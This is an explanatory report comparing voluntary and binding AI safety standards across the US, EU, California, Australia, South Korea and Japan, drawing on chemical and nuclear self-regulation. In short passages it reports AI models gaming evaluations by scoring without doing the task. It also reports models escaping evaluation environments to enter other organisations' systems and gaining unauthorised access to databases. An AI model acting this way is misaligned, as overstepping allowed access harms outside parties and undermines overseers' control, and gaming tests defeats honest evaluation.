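# Voluntary and binding AI safety standards: how they are written, enforced and kept up to date

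## What AI safety standards are and what makes them binding

AI safety standards are written specifications of what an AI model, or the organisation that builds it, should do to avoid causing serious harm. They cover, for example, how a developer tests a model before release, what records it keeps and how it responds to an accident. A standard need not have legal force. In other fields, committees have long written standards for work such as building pressure vessels or running medical laboratories, and legislatures may later require people to follow them. International committees, government institutes, industry groups and AI companies have all written standards for AI.

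Whether a company has to follow an AI safety standard depends on law outside the standard's text. A binding rule is a requirement that a public authority or court can enforce against a company even if the company never agreed to it. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law required the company to make. Much of the dispute over AI regulation in the United States, including California, and in the European Union concerns voluntary texts that acquire legal consequences through a contract, a statute or a regulator's decision.

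### One requirement in four forms

One example of a safety requirement is that a developer should test a new model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon or to break into computer networks. This requirement matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Laws often identify these models by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rule applies.

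A voluntary commitment to test AI models can be a single sentence, such as "We will test our most capable models for severe risks before we release them." This wording doesn't specify which risks, which tests, or what happens if the results are bad.

A safety framework is a document a company publishes on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do about them. For example, a company might commit to measuring, before release, how much a model helps non-experts plan a biological attack. If the model helps substantially, the company would hold it back until it has stronger safeguards. This makes the company's commitment more precise, but the company chose both the test and the threshold, and it can change either.

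A standard would state the requirement in terms any developer could use. Ideally it would specify the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and the scoring in enough detail that two teams working independently would agree on whether a model had passed.

A law adds rules on who must comply, who checks compliance and what happens after a breach. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, contains a version of this requirement. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models with standardised protocols and deliberately attack them to find weaknesses. Legislators left the protocols for others to write, so a duty can be binding while the technical text it depends on is still missing.

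### Degrees of legal force

The forms below are listed in order of legal force, from weakest to strongest. Their order of practical effect can differ, because a clause in a large customer's contract may change more behaviour than a statute that no agency has the staff to enforce.

A pledge alone has no legal force. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls, and an independent committee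 of the board should oversee the whole process. An auditor checks a company's conduct against stated criteria, while an evaluator tests the model directly. The accord creates no new regulatory requirement. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A signatory that skipped the independent audit would risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure, but nobody could bring a legal claim against it under the accord.

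Consumer-protection law can apply to some pledges. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and the states have similar laws. If a company tells customers that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities and then skips the tests, the Federal Trade Commission can act against the false statement. Because the offence is the deception, a company that never promised to test hasn't committed it, and one that openly withdraws its promise is much safer afterwards. This gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording such as "we take testing seriously", which is hard to prove false.

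Governments can also make a standard a condition of doing business with them. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, describes how this happened with the Cybersecurity Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2014 as voluntary guidance. In 2016 officials reorganised the annual security audits of federal agencies around the framework. A year later an executive order and a budget-office memo gave the agencies 90 days to report how they were implementing it, with their technology budgets at stake. Procurement rules then extended it to contractors. It remains voluntary for private operators of critical infrastructure. Liu contrasts this with the Obama administration's 2012 Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, which concerned companies that did not depend on federal money, so the government could not use its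 purchasing power to impose it. No legislator sponsored a 2015 bill to make its principles enforceable. AI looks more like the cybersecurity case, at least for companies that want federal customers. NIST has a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, to support the evaluation of AI during procurement.

California's SB 53, a 2025 statute, requires large frontier developers to write a safety framework that covers a list of topics, publish it and comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties if they do not. Developers still decide most of the framework's substance, so a company has to run demanding biological tests, for example, only if its framework promises them.

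In the EU, a standard can be formally optional and still carry considerable legal weight. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must treat the company as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The Commission describes this as moving the burden of proof onto public authorities. A provider may prove compliance another way, with less certainty about the outcome. Where no suitable harmonised standards exist, the Commission may adopt its own technical requirements, called common specifications. Providers of general-purpose models may sign and follow a code of practice to show that they meet their duties, but this does not bring the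 presumption of conformity. Several American states offer a related reward called a safe harbour, which protects a company from liability if it followed a named standard. Liu cites Ohio, Iowa, Connecticut and Utah, where an organisation sued over a data breach has a defence if its security programme followed a recognised standard such as NIST's.

A rule that the law imposes directly applies to a company whatever it has signed or published. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine practices that the Act prohibits, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, takes effect in December 2026. The Act also directly imposes a duty to evaluate models with systemic risk.

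A licence is stronger still, because the developer must get permission before release, as a drug maker does, rather than answer for the product afterwards. Neither the United States, California nor the EU requires one for frontier models. The Next Web reported that an early draft of a US executive order contained a mandatory 90-day review before release. Trump rejected that draft in May 2026 and on 2 June signed a narrower order, Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a voluntary framework in which developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. A stricter law could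 still build on parts of the order. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's briefing, points to the review window and the classified benchmarks that the National Security Agency will administer.

### Who maintains the texts, and who can compel

The EU AI Office is the only body that writes or maintains any of the main texts and belongs to an authority that can penalise a developer for not complying.

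| Body | Who belongs to it | Main document | Power to compel developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | National standards bodies | ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), on AI management systems | None |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Experts who join through European national standards bodies | EN 18286 (2026), on quality management | None |
| NIST | US federal agency staff | AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | None |
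| NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation | US federal agency staff | Evaluation reports and guidelines | None; it tests by agreement |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government staff | Evaluation reports and Inspect, a free testing toolkit | None; it tests by agreement |
| EU AI Office | European Commission staff | General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which outside experts drafted | Yes: the Commission can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines |
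| Frontier Model Forum | AI companies, including its founders Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | Technical reports on safety practice | None |
| Individual developers | Their own staff | Their safety frameworks | Only over themselves and their suppliers |

The first two are standards bodies, which draft and maintain standards by a set procedure. SC 42 is a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its members are countries, and a company's engineers take part through their country's standards body. The American National Standards Institute runs the committee's secretariat, and ISO lists liaison organisations including Consumers International and the World Trade Organization.

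CEN and CENELEC, two of the recognised European standards organisations, set up JTC 21 in 2021. The Commission has asked them for AI Act standards in ten areas, including risk management, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. European committees may adopt an international standard whole, and the Commission prefers this where the text fits. It judged that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit, because the standard's goals and definitions differ from those of the quality management system that the AI Act requires, so it asked for a new standard. National standards bodies must follow CEN and CENELEC's rules on turning a finished European standard into a national one, but developers remain free to ignore the standard.

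The two government institutes depend on access that developers choose to give. The American one began as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Its current web page is titled NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which matches the vocabulary that Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt in September 2026. The American institute helps industry develop voluntary standards, and it tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* reports such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The UK institute works in much the same way and has run joint tests with its American counterpart.

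### Management-system standards and performance standards

ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 are management-system standards, which govern how an organisation works. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) describes the European standard as requirements and guidance for establishing, implementing, maintaining and continually improving a quality management system. An auditor checks, for example, whether the company has assigned responsibilities, documented its procedures and followed up on faults. A performance standard instead sets a result the product must reach, as a crash test does for a car. For a frontier model, it might cap the share of expert-written requests for help with a cyberattack that the model fulfils.

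A company can meet a management-system standard in full and still release a dangerous model, provided that it followed its procedures. Good procedures presumably make that less likely, but the certificate covers only how the company is managed.

AI has many management standards but few that set required results, mainly because measurement is immature. Luis Aranda, an economist at the OECD, said at a 2026 summit that standards describe what good looks like, but "they don't tell you how to measure good" (White, *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*). A model's score can change with the wording of the prompt, the tools it has and the number of attempts. Models also sometimes find a way to score without doing the task. NIST is still taking public comments, until 22 February 2027, on draft practices for measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives a person attempting a task. A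 committee has no sound basis for setting a limit on uplift until evaluators agree on how to measure it.

There are other reasons why standards tend to contain management requirements rather than performance limits. Setting a limit requires a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and national delegations will agree more readily on record-keeping. The same management requirements can also apply to a hospital-software firm and a bank, and certifiers already know how to audit them. And a published test loses value once developers can train their models on it. Executive Order 14409 avoids that problem by keeping its benchmark classified, but outsiders then cannot see where the threshold lies or judge whether it is sensible. The European programme also started with management requirements. The Commission's ten areas include accuracy and robustness, which are closer to performance, but the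 first standard to appear was the one on quality management, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).

### Enforcement gaps and ageing texts

One problem with every attempt to make these standards work is the enforcement gap, the difference between what a standard calls for and what anyone can detect and compel. For example, the White House accord calls for an outside auditor but gives no public body the right to read the auditor's report. Stronger legal force narrows the gap only if someone can also detect breaches. A regulator that can fine a company for skipping a test still has to find out that the company skipped it, and few people outside the developers have the skills to judge whether a test was any good.

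The other problem is that standards become outdated faster than committees revise them. SC 42's advisory group on a management-system standard dates from October 2019, and SC 42 approved a project plan for ISO/IEC 42001 in October 2020 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). The standard was published in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT had changed what most people meant by AI. The revision interval, the time between one version of a standard and the next, adds to the delay. Companies were already selling AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, when NIST's centre launched an initiative on standards for them in February 2026.

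Even the requirement to test a model before release is out of date, because it assumes that the danger begins when the public gets the model. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. The testing itself exposed outsiders to the model, and a developer could have complied with a rule about release while this happened.

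## Deciding whether a standard should be voluntary or binding

A government that wants AI developers to test for dangerous capabilities can ask them or order them to do so. Companies may ignore a request once complying becomes expensive, while an order may force every developer to run a test that turns out to measure nothing useful. Which risk is worse depends on the harm in question and on what the government can monitor and enforce, so it makes more sense to choose separately for each requirement than once for AI as a whole.

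### Five criteria

The first things to consider are how severe the harm could be and whether it could be undone, because the case for waiting to see whether a voluntary commitment works gets weaker as the harm gets worse and more permanent. People harmed by a chatbot's bad tax advice can complain, recover their money and switch to a competitor. If a model helps someone release a pathogen, no later correction can repair the harm. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, also can't recall the copies.

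The second criterion is whether outsiders can observe compliance. Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework, but not whether it ran its safety tests properly. When outsiders can't observe compliance, that favors a binding standard only if the standard comes with a power to inspect.

Third, the choice depends partly on whether a safety measure would make a company lose ground to rivals. Developers already want to stop thieves from stealing their models, so a voluntary security standard has a decent chance of being followed. A voluntary testing standard is less likely to be followed if it means delaying a release by two months, because rivals can use that time to catch up.

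The state of the science matters because a binding rule must set definite requirements. But even while evaluators disagree about how to measure a danger, the law can require developers to look for it, keep records and report accidents.

Finally, a binding standard needs a regulator that can enforce it, with staff who can notice what is missing from a test report and the authority to demand it. Without them, the rule gives the public false reassurance, and honest companies pay for compliance while others don't.

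For frontier models, these criteria conflict. The case for binding rules is that the possible harms are severe, much of the testing is hidden from outsiders and delay is harmful. The case for caution about imposing them is that measurement is immature and regulators are short of experts. A reasonable compromise is to bind developers to the duties that depend least on immature science, such as testing, keeping records, disclosing information and admitting inspectors, and to leave the choice of test to a document that experts can revise.

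### Two companies and a skipped test

A small example shows why competition matters so much. Two developers are about to release similar models, and each must decide whether to run a full set of safety tests first. A higher number means a better outcome for that company.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A skips** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

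If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 1 by testing and 2 by skipping. So A does better by skipping, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both skip and get 2, although each would get 3 if both tested. Signing a joint promise to test doesn't help by itself, because it doesn't change these payoffs.

Suppose a company that skips testing expects to lose *p* in penalties. If its rival tests, skipping is worth 4 − *p* and testing is worth 3. If its rival skips, skipping is worth 2 − *p* and testing is worth 1. Testing is better in both cases if *p* is greater than 1. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. If that chance is one in ten, the fine has to exceed 10, which is more than double the best result either company can get.

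A reputational reward can have the same effect without a law. If customers or investors favour companies that test, by an amount *r*, then testing is worth 3 + *r* compared with 4 for not testing, or 1 + *r* compared with 2. Testing is therefore the better choice in both cases when *r* is greater than 1. Smaller amounts of *p* and *r* also work if they add up to more than 1.

Reputation, like fines, depends on detection, because the reward goes to companies that people *believe* have tested. A company that skips the tests, says it ran them and escapes detection also collects *r*, so it again does better than a company that tests, with 4 + *r* against 3 + *r*. If outsiders expose such a lie with probability *q*, and the liar then loses the reward, testing is the better choice only when *q* times *r* is greater than 1.

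Developers release models repeatedly, so each company could test for as long as the other does and stop testing permanently after the first breach. A company that skips testing then gains 1 once and loses 1 in every later round. The promise to test can hold without a regulator if each company can see what the other does and values each release at least half as much as the one before. A company that expects the next model to settle the race won't care much about later rounds.

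### The case for voluntary standards

The people who know most about testing frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them. The national commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill wrote that, in technically complex industries generally, few people have the necessary expertise and governments can't match private salaries. A statute written without these experts may require the wrong tests. However, a law can require companies to use their expertise, as California's SB 53 does with safety frameworks. Companies may also not be candid about what they know. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that oil companies documented climate risks internally and that tobacco companies suppressed independent research, though it doesn't attribute the same motives to AI developers.

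A better argument for waiting is that early rules can entrench bad methods. Once a law requires a test, companies hire people to pass it, consultants sell preparation for it and inspectors train on it, so they all have a stake in keeping it. Bommasani and colleagues use the early internet to show how initial design choices can persist after their risks become clear. They also note that multiple-choice exams written for humans may be a poor guide to what a model can do in actual use. If so, a law requiring such exams would have mandated the wrong measurement.

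But waiting can also be risky, a problem that Bommasani and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", a term from an international scientific report on AI safety. Policymakers who act early on limited evidence may impose measures that are ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for better evidence, the danger may arrive before anyone is ready for it or when it is too late to reduce it. The California group recommends starting with rules that produce evidence, including public disclosure, access for outside researchers and reporting of accidents. They also reject the idea that only harm that has already happened counts as evidence, since people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode.

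In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as an attempt to ease this dilemma and report that some risks that were hypothetical when the law passed have since been documented. Models have exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. The argument for waiting is therefore weaker for cybersecurity than it was in 2025. It is stronger for biological attacks, where policymakers still rely mostly on tests and expert judgement. However, rules that only gather evidence help little if the first clear evidence is itself a catastrophe.

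Voluntary standards are also faster to set up. Companies and officials can agree a pledge in weeks, while a statute can take years and its technical standards even longer. That makes pledges useful as a stopgap, but a company can abandon one just as quickly, and AI companies have a mixed record of keeping theirs. A voluntary regime also does not always spare companies from compulsion. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) notes that on 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed the order creating a voluntary review of new models, the government took export control action over the cybersecurity implications of Anthropic's latest models. Companies might well prefer a binding rule they can read in advance to a general power that officials use at short notice.

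Large firms may also capture binding rules, bending them or the regulator to their own interests. They can afford lobbyists and compliance departments that a start-up can't. US nuclear regulation is a cautionary example. Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) accused the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of letting known safety problems persist. Five years later, according to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*, inspectors worried about corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio prepared an emergency shutdown order, but senior officials held off, partly to protect the plant's finances. In February 2002 workers found that corrosive fluid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor vessel's steel.

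Regulatory capture is a serious objection to badly run regulators, but it is a weak argument for voluntary standards, which companies control from the start. The NRC also had an inspector general, who investigated why officials had delayed at Davis-Besse and reported the reasons to the public. Few industry bodies have anyone in that role. The worry about small firms is easier to address, since a compute threshold can exempt them from the most expensive duties.

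### The case for binding rules

Competitive pressure, as in the two-company example, is the main argument for binding rules. Defenders of voluntary standards can fairly reply that real companies face other pressures too. A bank choosing an AI supplier may insist on test results, and a developer with a bad safety record may lose researchers. These incentives are real, but they are strongest for faults that customers notice. A bank cares much more about whether a model leaks the bank's data than about whether the model could help a stranger make a weapon.

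Voluntary commitments also don't cover companies that refuse to sign, and the company least willing to test is presumably the least likely to join. In the example, that company gets 4 while the signatory that keeps its word gets 1. Laws have limited reach too. A Californian or European statute can apply to a foreign company that sells there, but it is hard to enforce against a developer abroad that simply posts its weights online. International pledges can sometimes cover companies that no single legislature can reach, if those companies agree.

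A law can also uncover conduct that companies would rather hide, by compelling them to produce documents and protecting employees who report problems. In 2004, the US Securities and Exchange Commission relied instead on a voluntary programme that let large investment banks assess their own risks. According to the Deepwater Horizon commission, the agency's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed", after firms such as Bear Stearns had failed to gauge their exposure to falling house prices. The best argument for voluntary standards here is that people speak more frankly when they don't fear punishment. An engineer may describe a near miss to a colleague from another company but not to a prosecutor. A binding regime can allow for this by keeping some accident reports confidential and reserving penalties for concealment and serious breaches.

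The example gives each company only 2 when both skip testing, which assumes that unsafe releases hurt the companies themselves. If most of the damage falls on the public, each company might get 3.5 instead. Both would then prefer that nobody test, so they wouldn't even want a joint pledge. The expected penalty would have to exceed 2.5, instead of 1, to make testing the better choice whatever the rival did.

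American utilities opposed federal and state regulation of coal ash, the toxic waste from coal-fired power stations, and followed a voluntary plan instead. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash, which covered much of Roane County and polluted its rivers. Liability law is one alternative to regulation. It makes companies pay their victims afterwards without setting rules for how they run their plants. It works when victims can prove who harmed them and the company has enough money to pay, but neither is certain after an AI-assisted attack.

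### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry offers an unusually good test of a voluntary standard. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Every member had to adopt it. The codes required companies to reduce waste, for example, but didn't specify by how much. Members assessed themselves each year without outside audits, and when researchers examined the results, the association hadn't expelled anyone for falling short.

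King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the programme with non-members, using data on 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They took the toxic emissions that federal law requires plants to report, weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect for its size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than was typical for their sector were more likely to be members.

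By one method, members improved more slowly than non-members after joining. King and Lenox then compared each company with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between companies, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. But this second test had little data to draw on, because few companies joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme made members worse, and more confident that it hadn't made them better. Total emissions across the industry fell by nearly half in the period, so a company looking only at its own progress could easily have credited the programme with a fall that non-members shared.

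Later studies found mixed results. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. But over the same years, membership appears to have prevented between 0.66 and 2.99 accidents per 100 plants annually, depending on the statistical method. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on the neighbours. Voluntary standards may therefore work well where they help companies do something they already want to do.

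In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the criticism by citing a modernised management system and third-party verification of a new security programme. Responsible Care made third-party certification mandatory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions on average. Auditors who check management practices may confirm that a company has a waste-reduction programme without making it reduce much waste. Independent audits may therefore not be enough to make a voluntary AI standard effective.

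### The nuclear industry's peer reviews

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the best-known success of industry self-regulation. American utilities founded it in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, an early book-length account, treats it as a surprising success.

INPO's inspections were much tougher than anything in Responsible Care. At the time of the Deepwater Horizon commission's inquiry, a team of about 20 people, many of them on loan from other utilities, spent two weeks at each site every two years and several more weeks on preparation and review. INPO graded each site from 1 to 5, where a 5 meant problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown. Its president then read the grades to the utilities' chief executives in private, and any executive with a 4 had to explain it on the spot. Good grades also lowered a plant's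 insurance premiums, and a utility that left INPO would probably have lost its insurance.

The NRC's power to close a plant backed up INPO's work. INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in December 1984, including workers asleep on the job. When the owner's response didn't satisfy INPO, the NRC ordered a shutdown. An industry panel then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. The arrangement continues today, and in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), INPO lists 22 members and a budget of about $110 million. INPO keeps its plant reports confidential, but if it learns that a utility has broken federal rules without reporting it, it must make sure the NRC finds out.

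The Deepwater Horizon commission credited INPO with helping the industry to cut emergency reactor shutdowns and to reduce the rate of collective radiation accidents by a factor of six compared with the 1980s. Nobody can say how much of this improvement INPO caused, because every American operator was a member, which leaves no non-members for comparison, and the NRC and insurers were inspecting the same plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether an organisation that utilities pay for can judge them impartially, and Davis-Besse's owner was a member when the hole formed.

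King and Lenox themselves drew the contrast with Responsible Care, and suggested that self-regulation may need penalties from well-informed outsiders. That seems right, but the two cases differ in too many other ways to prove it.

### Where the comparisons with AI fail

INPO's model fits AI in that there are few frontier developers, so their chief executives could meet in one room, but most of the other conditions are missing. American reactors sit at fixed sites and use a small number of known designs, while AI developers change their models every few months and their customers run them in unplanned ways. When INPO began, regulation also limited competition between utilities, so plant managers could teach each other without losing business. AI developers guard their methods, and the Deepwater Horizon commission saw trade secrets and antitrust law as obstacles to copying INPO in the oil industry.

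The utilities also expected another meltdown to threaten all of them, so each had a reason to care about the worst operator. An accident at one AI company might damage the whole industry in the same way, or it might just send customers to a competitor. The NRC also has routine authority over reactors, and no American agency has anything like it for shutting down a frontier model.

The chemical comparison has a different weakness, which is that safety is harder to measure in AI. King and Lenox could show that Responsible Care disappointed only because federal law required both members and non-members to report their emissions in pounds. Nobody has a comparable count for AI. The worst AI harms would also be rare, so a company could behave recklessly for years and still have a clean record. The chemical evidence is therefore more discouraging for voluntary AI standards, since Responsible Care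 fell short even though outsiders could measure the industry unusually well. A regulator would face the same lack of data, which also weakens the case for copying another industry's binding rules unchanged.

### Australia, South Korea and Japan

In September 2024 Australia published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard with ten "guardrails". Gradient Institute's *Australian Government releases mandatory AI guardrails paper and voluntary AI safety standard* reports that an accompanying paper proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. The voluntary standard was partly preparation for binding rules, as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Introduction to the standard* says it set expectations for future legislation. But in August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended against mandatory guardrails, and in October six voluntary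 practices replaced the standard. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in Australia* notes that these practices create no new right to sue.

Then, on 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a national framework, an Office of AI and legislation for 2027. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* interprets this as a decision that AI needs its own binding rules. *Australia's new AI rules protect data centres, not citizens* (Pearls and Irritations, 2026) argues that the framework is all about infrastructure and lacks guardrails for citizens. Which view is right will depend on the details of the legislation. Australia's experience supports both sides of the speed argument. Officials replaced a voluntary standard in about a year, but companies that prepared for mandatory guardrails in 2024 still don't know what the law will require.

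South Korea chose a statute, the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and to manage risks in "high-impact" uses such as health care. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations must also assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. In terms of the two-company example, the duty is binding, but the expected penalty for a large developer is close to zero.

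Japan's 2025 AI law has no fines. It asks companies to cooperate with government policy, and it lets officials investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and advise the companies involved. Existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright, still apply. The AI law relies on companies wanting to avoid official criticism, which may be a strong motive for a Japanese firm that works closely with the government and a weaker one for a foreign developer. For that developer, the Korean and Japanese laws differ less than their legal form suggests. Ignoring official advice in Japan would risk bad publicity, while ignoring a corrective order in South Korea would risk the same publicity and a $20,000 fine.

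## Writing voluntary commitments and checking whether they are kept

A company faces consequences for breaking a voluntary commitment only if somebody notices. Its drafters therefore need to settle, before anyone signs, what would count as breaking it and how an outsider would find out. The main AI pledges since 2023 mostly leave both questions open, although some of their clauses are much easier to check than others.

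### What makes a pledge checkable

Five additions would turn a vague promise such as "we take testing seriously" into one that an outsider could check.

A voluntary commitment needs to name a specific act that the company either does or fails to do, such as measuring how much its newest model helps untrained people plan a biological attack. It also needs a date, because otherwise a company that has done nothing can always say the work is still under way. Finally, it needs an observable result, such as a published report, so that outsiders have something to look for when the date arrives.

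A company's report on its pledge can be incomplete or wrong, so the pledge should name a checker who can see the records behind the report. The pledge should also set a consequence for failure, which doesn't have to come from a government. For example, the company can promise not to release a product until the checker has finished, or sign a contract that lets customers leave if it misses a deadline. If it lies to customers about keeping its promise, it may also face a penalty under laws against deception.

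With all five additions, the promise might read: "By 30 June we will measure how much our newest model helps untrained people plan a biological attack, and publish the results. An evaluator, named here, will inspect our records and publish an opinion of the test. We will not sell the model to new customers until then." A journalist could check most of this by looking online after 30 June to see what was published.

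A pledge can pass all five tests and still be worthless. For example, a company could promise to publish a blog post about safety by Friday. Fewer companies may also sign a precise pledge, since it is easier to show that they have broken it.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 seven companies agreed to a set of commitments that the Biden administration had negotiated. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to:

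- attack their own models to find weaknesses, which developers call red-teaming
- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect the weights of unreleased models
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated audio and images
- report publicly on what their models can and can't do
- research risks to society
- work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

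The Associated Press's *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden's AI safeguards* (2023) noted that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The White House meant the commitments as a stopgap until Congress passed a law, and the companies said they would follow them until regulations on the same subjects came into force. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the commitments.

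The commitments also covered only some of the signatories' models. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that the July text applied only to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4, so a company whose newest model was no more powerful than these had nothing to test or report. The September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. This brought in developers with weaker models, but still left out any smaller, cheaper model that a company released alongside its flagship.

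In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories included Zhipu.ai of China, Mistral AI of France and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, as well as most of the large American developers. Their central promise was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds in their frameworks.

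Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each published a framework in February 2025. They might have done so anyway, but the timing suggests that a clear task and a deadline can get companies to act even without a penalty. The Seoul text was weaker on compliance, since outsiders could see whether a company had a framework but not whether its staff followed it.

### The federal review of new models

Executive Order 14409 doesn't record any promise by developers to take part in its voluntary review, so a developer that ignores the review hasn't broken one. The order's window also has a maximum of 30 days but no minimum, so a company can take part by handing over its model one day before releasing it to other trusted partners.

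The review is stronger than any of the other pledges in that it names the federal government as the checker, and the government can test the model itself instead of reading the company's account of it. The public benefits much less because the benchmark is classified. A company could do badly on the tests and release the model anyway, and its customers might never hear about it.

According to Liu, people in industry called the order a sensible first attempt, while critics called it toothless. Some policy groups immediately asked Congress to make the review mandatory. Not all developers oppose binding rules. That same week, OpenAI published a proposal for a federal framework that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). This fits the two-company example, in which each developer prefers both companies testing to neither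 testing.

By July the government was negotiating more detailed voluntary standards with the companies. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the standards would set benchmarks and timelines for advanced models and clarify who gets access to those models at home and abroad. These standards could supply the specific actions and dates that the order lacks.

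### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The document known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*. It fits on one page and starts from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Its four steps are internal controls, a team that the company will "empower" to check them, an independent auditor and a board committee. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should also ensure that models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. The committee will evaluate the reports from the internal team and the auditor.

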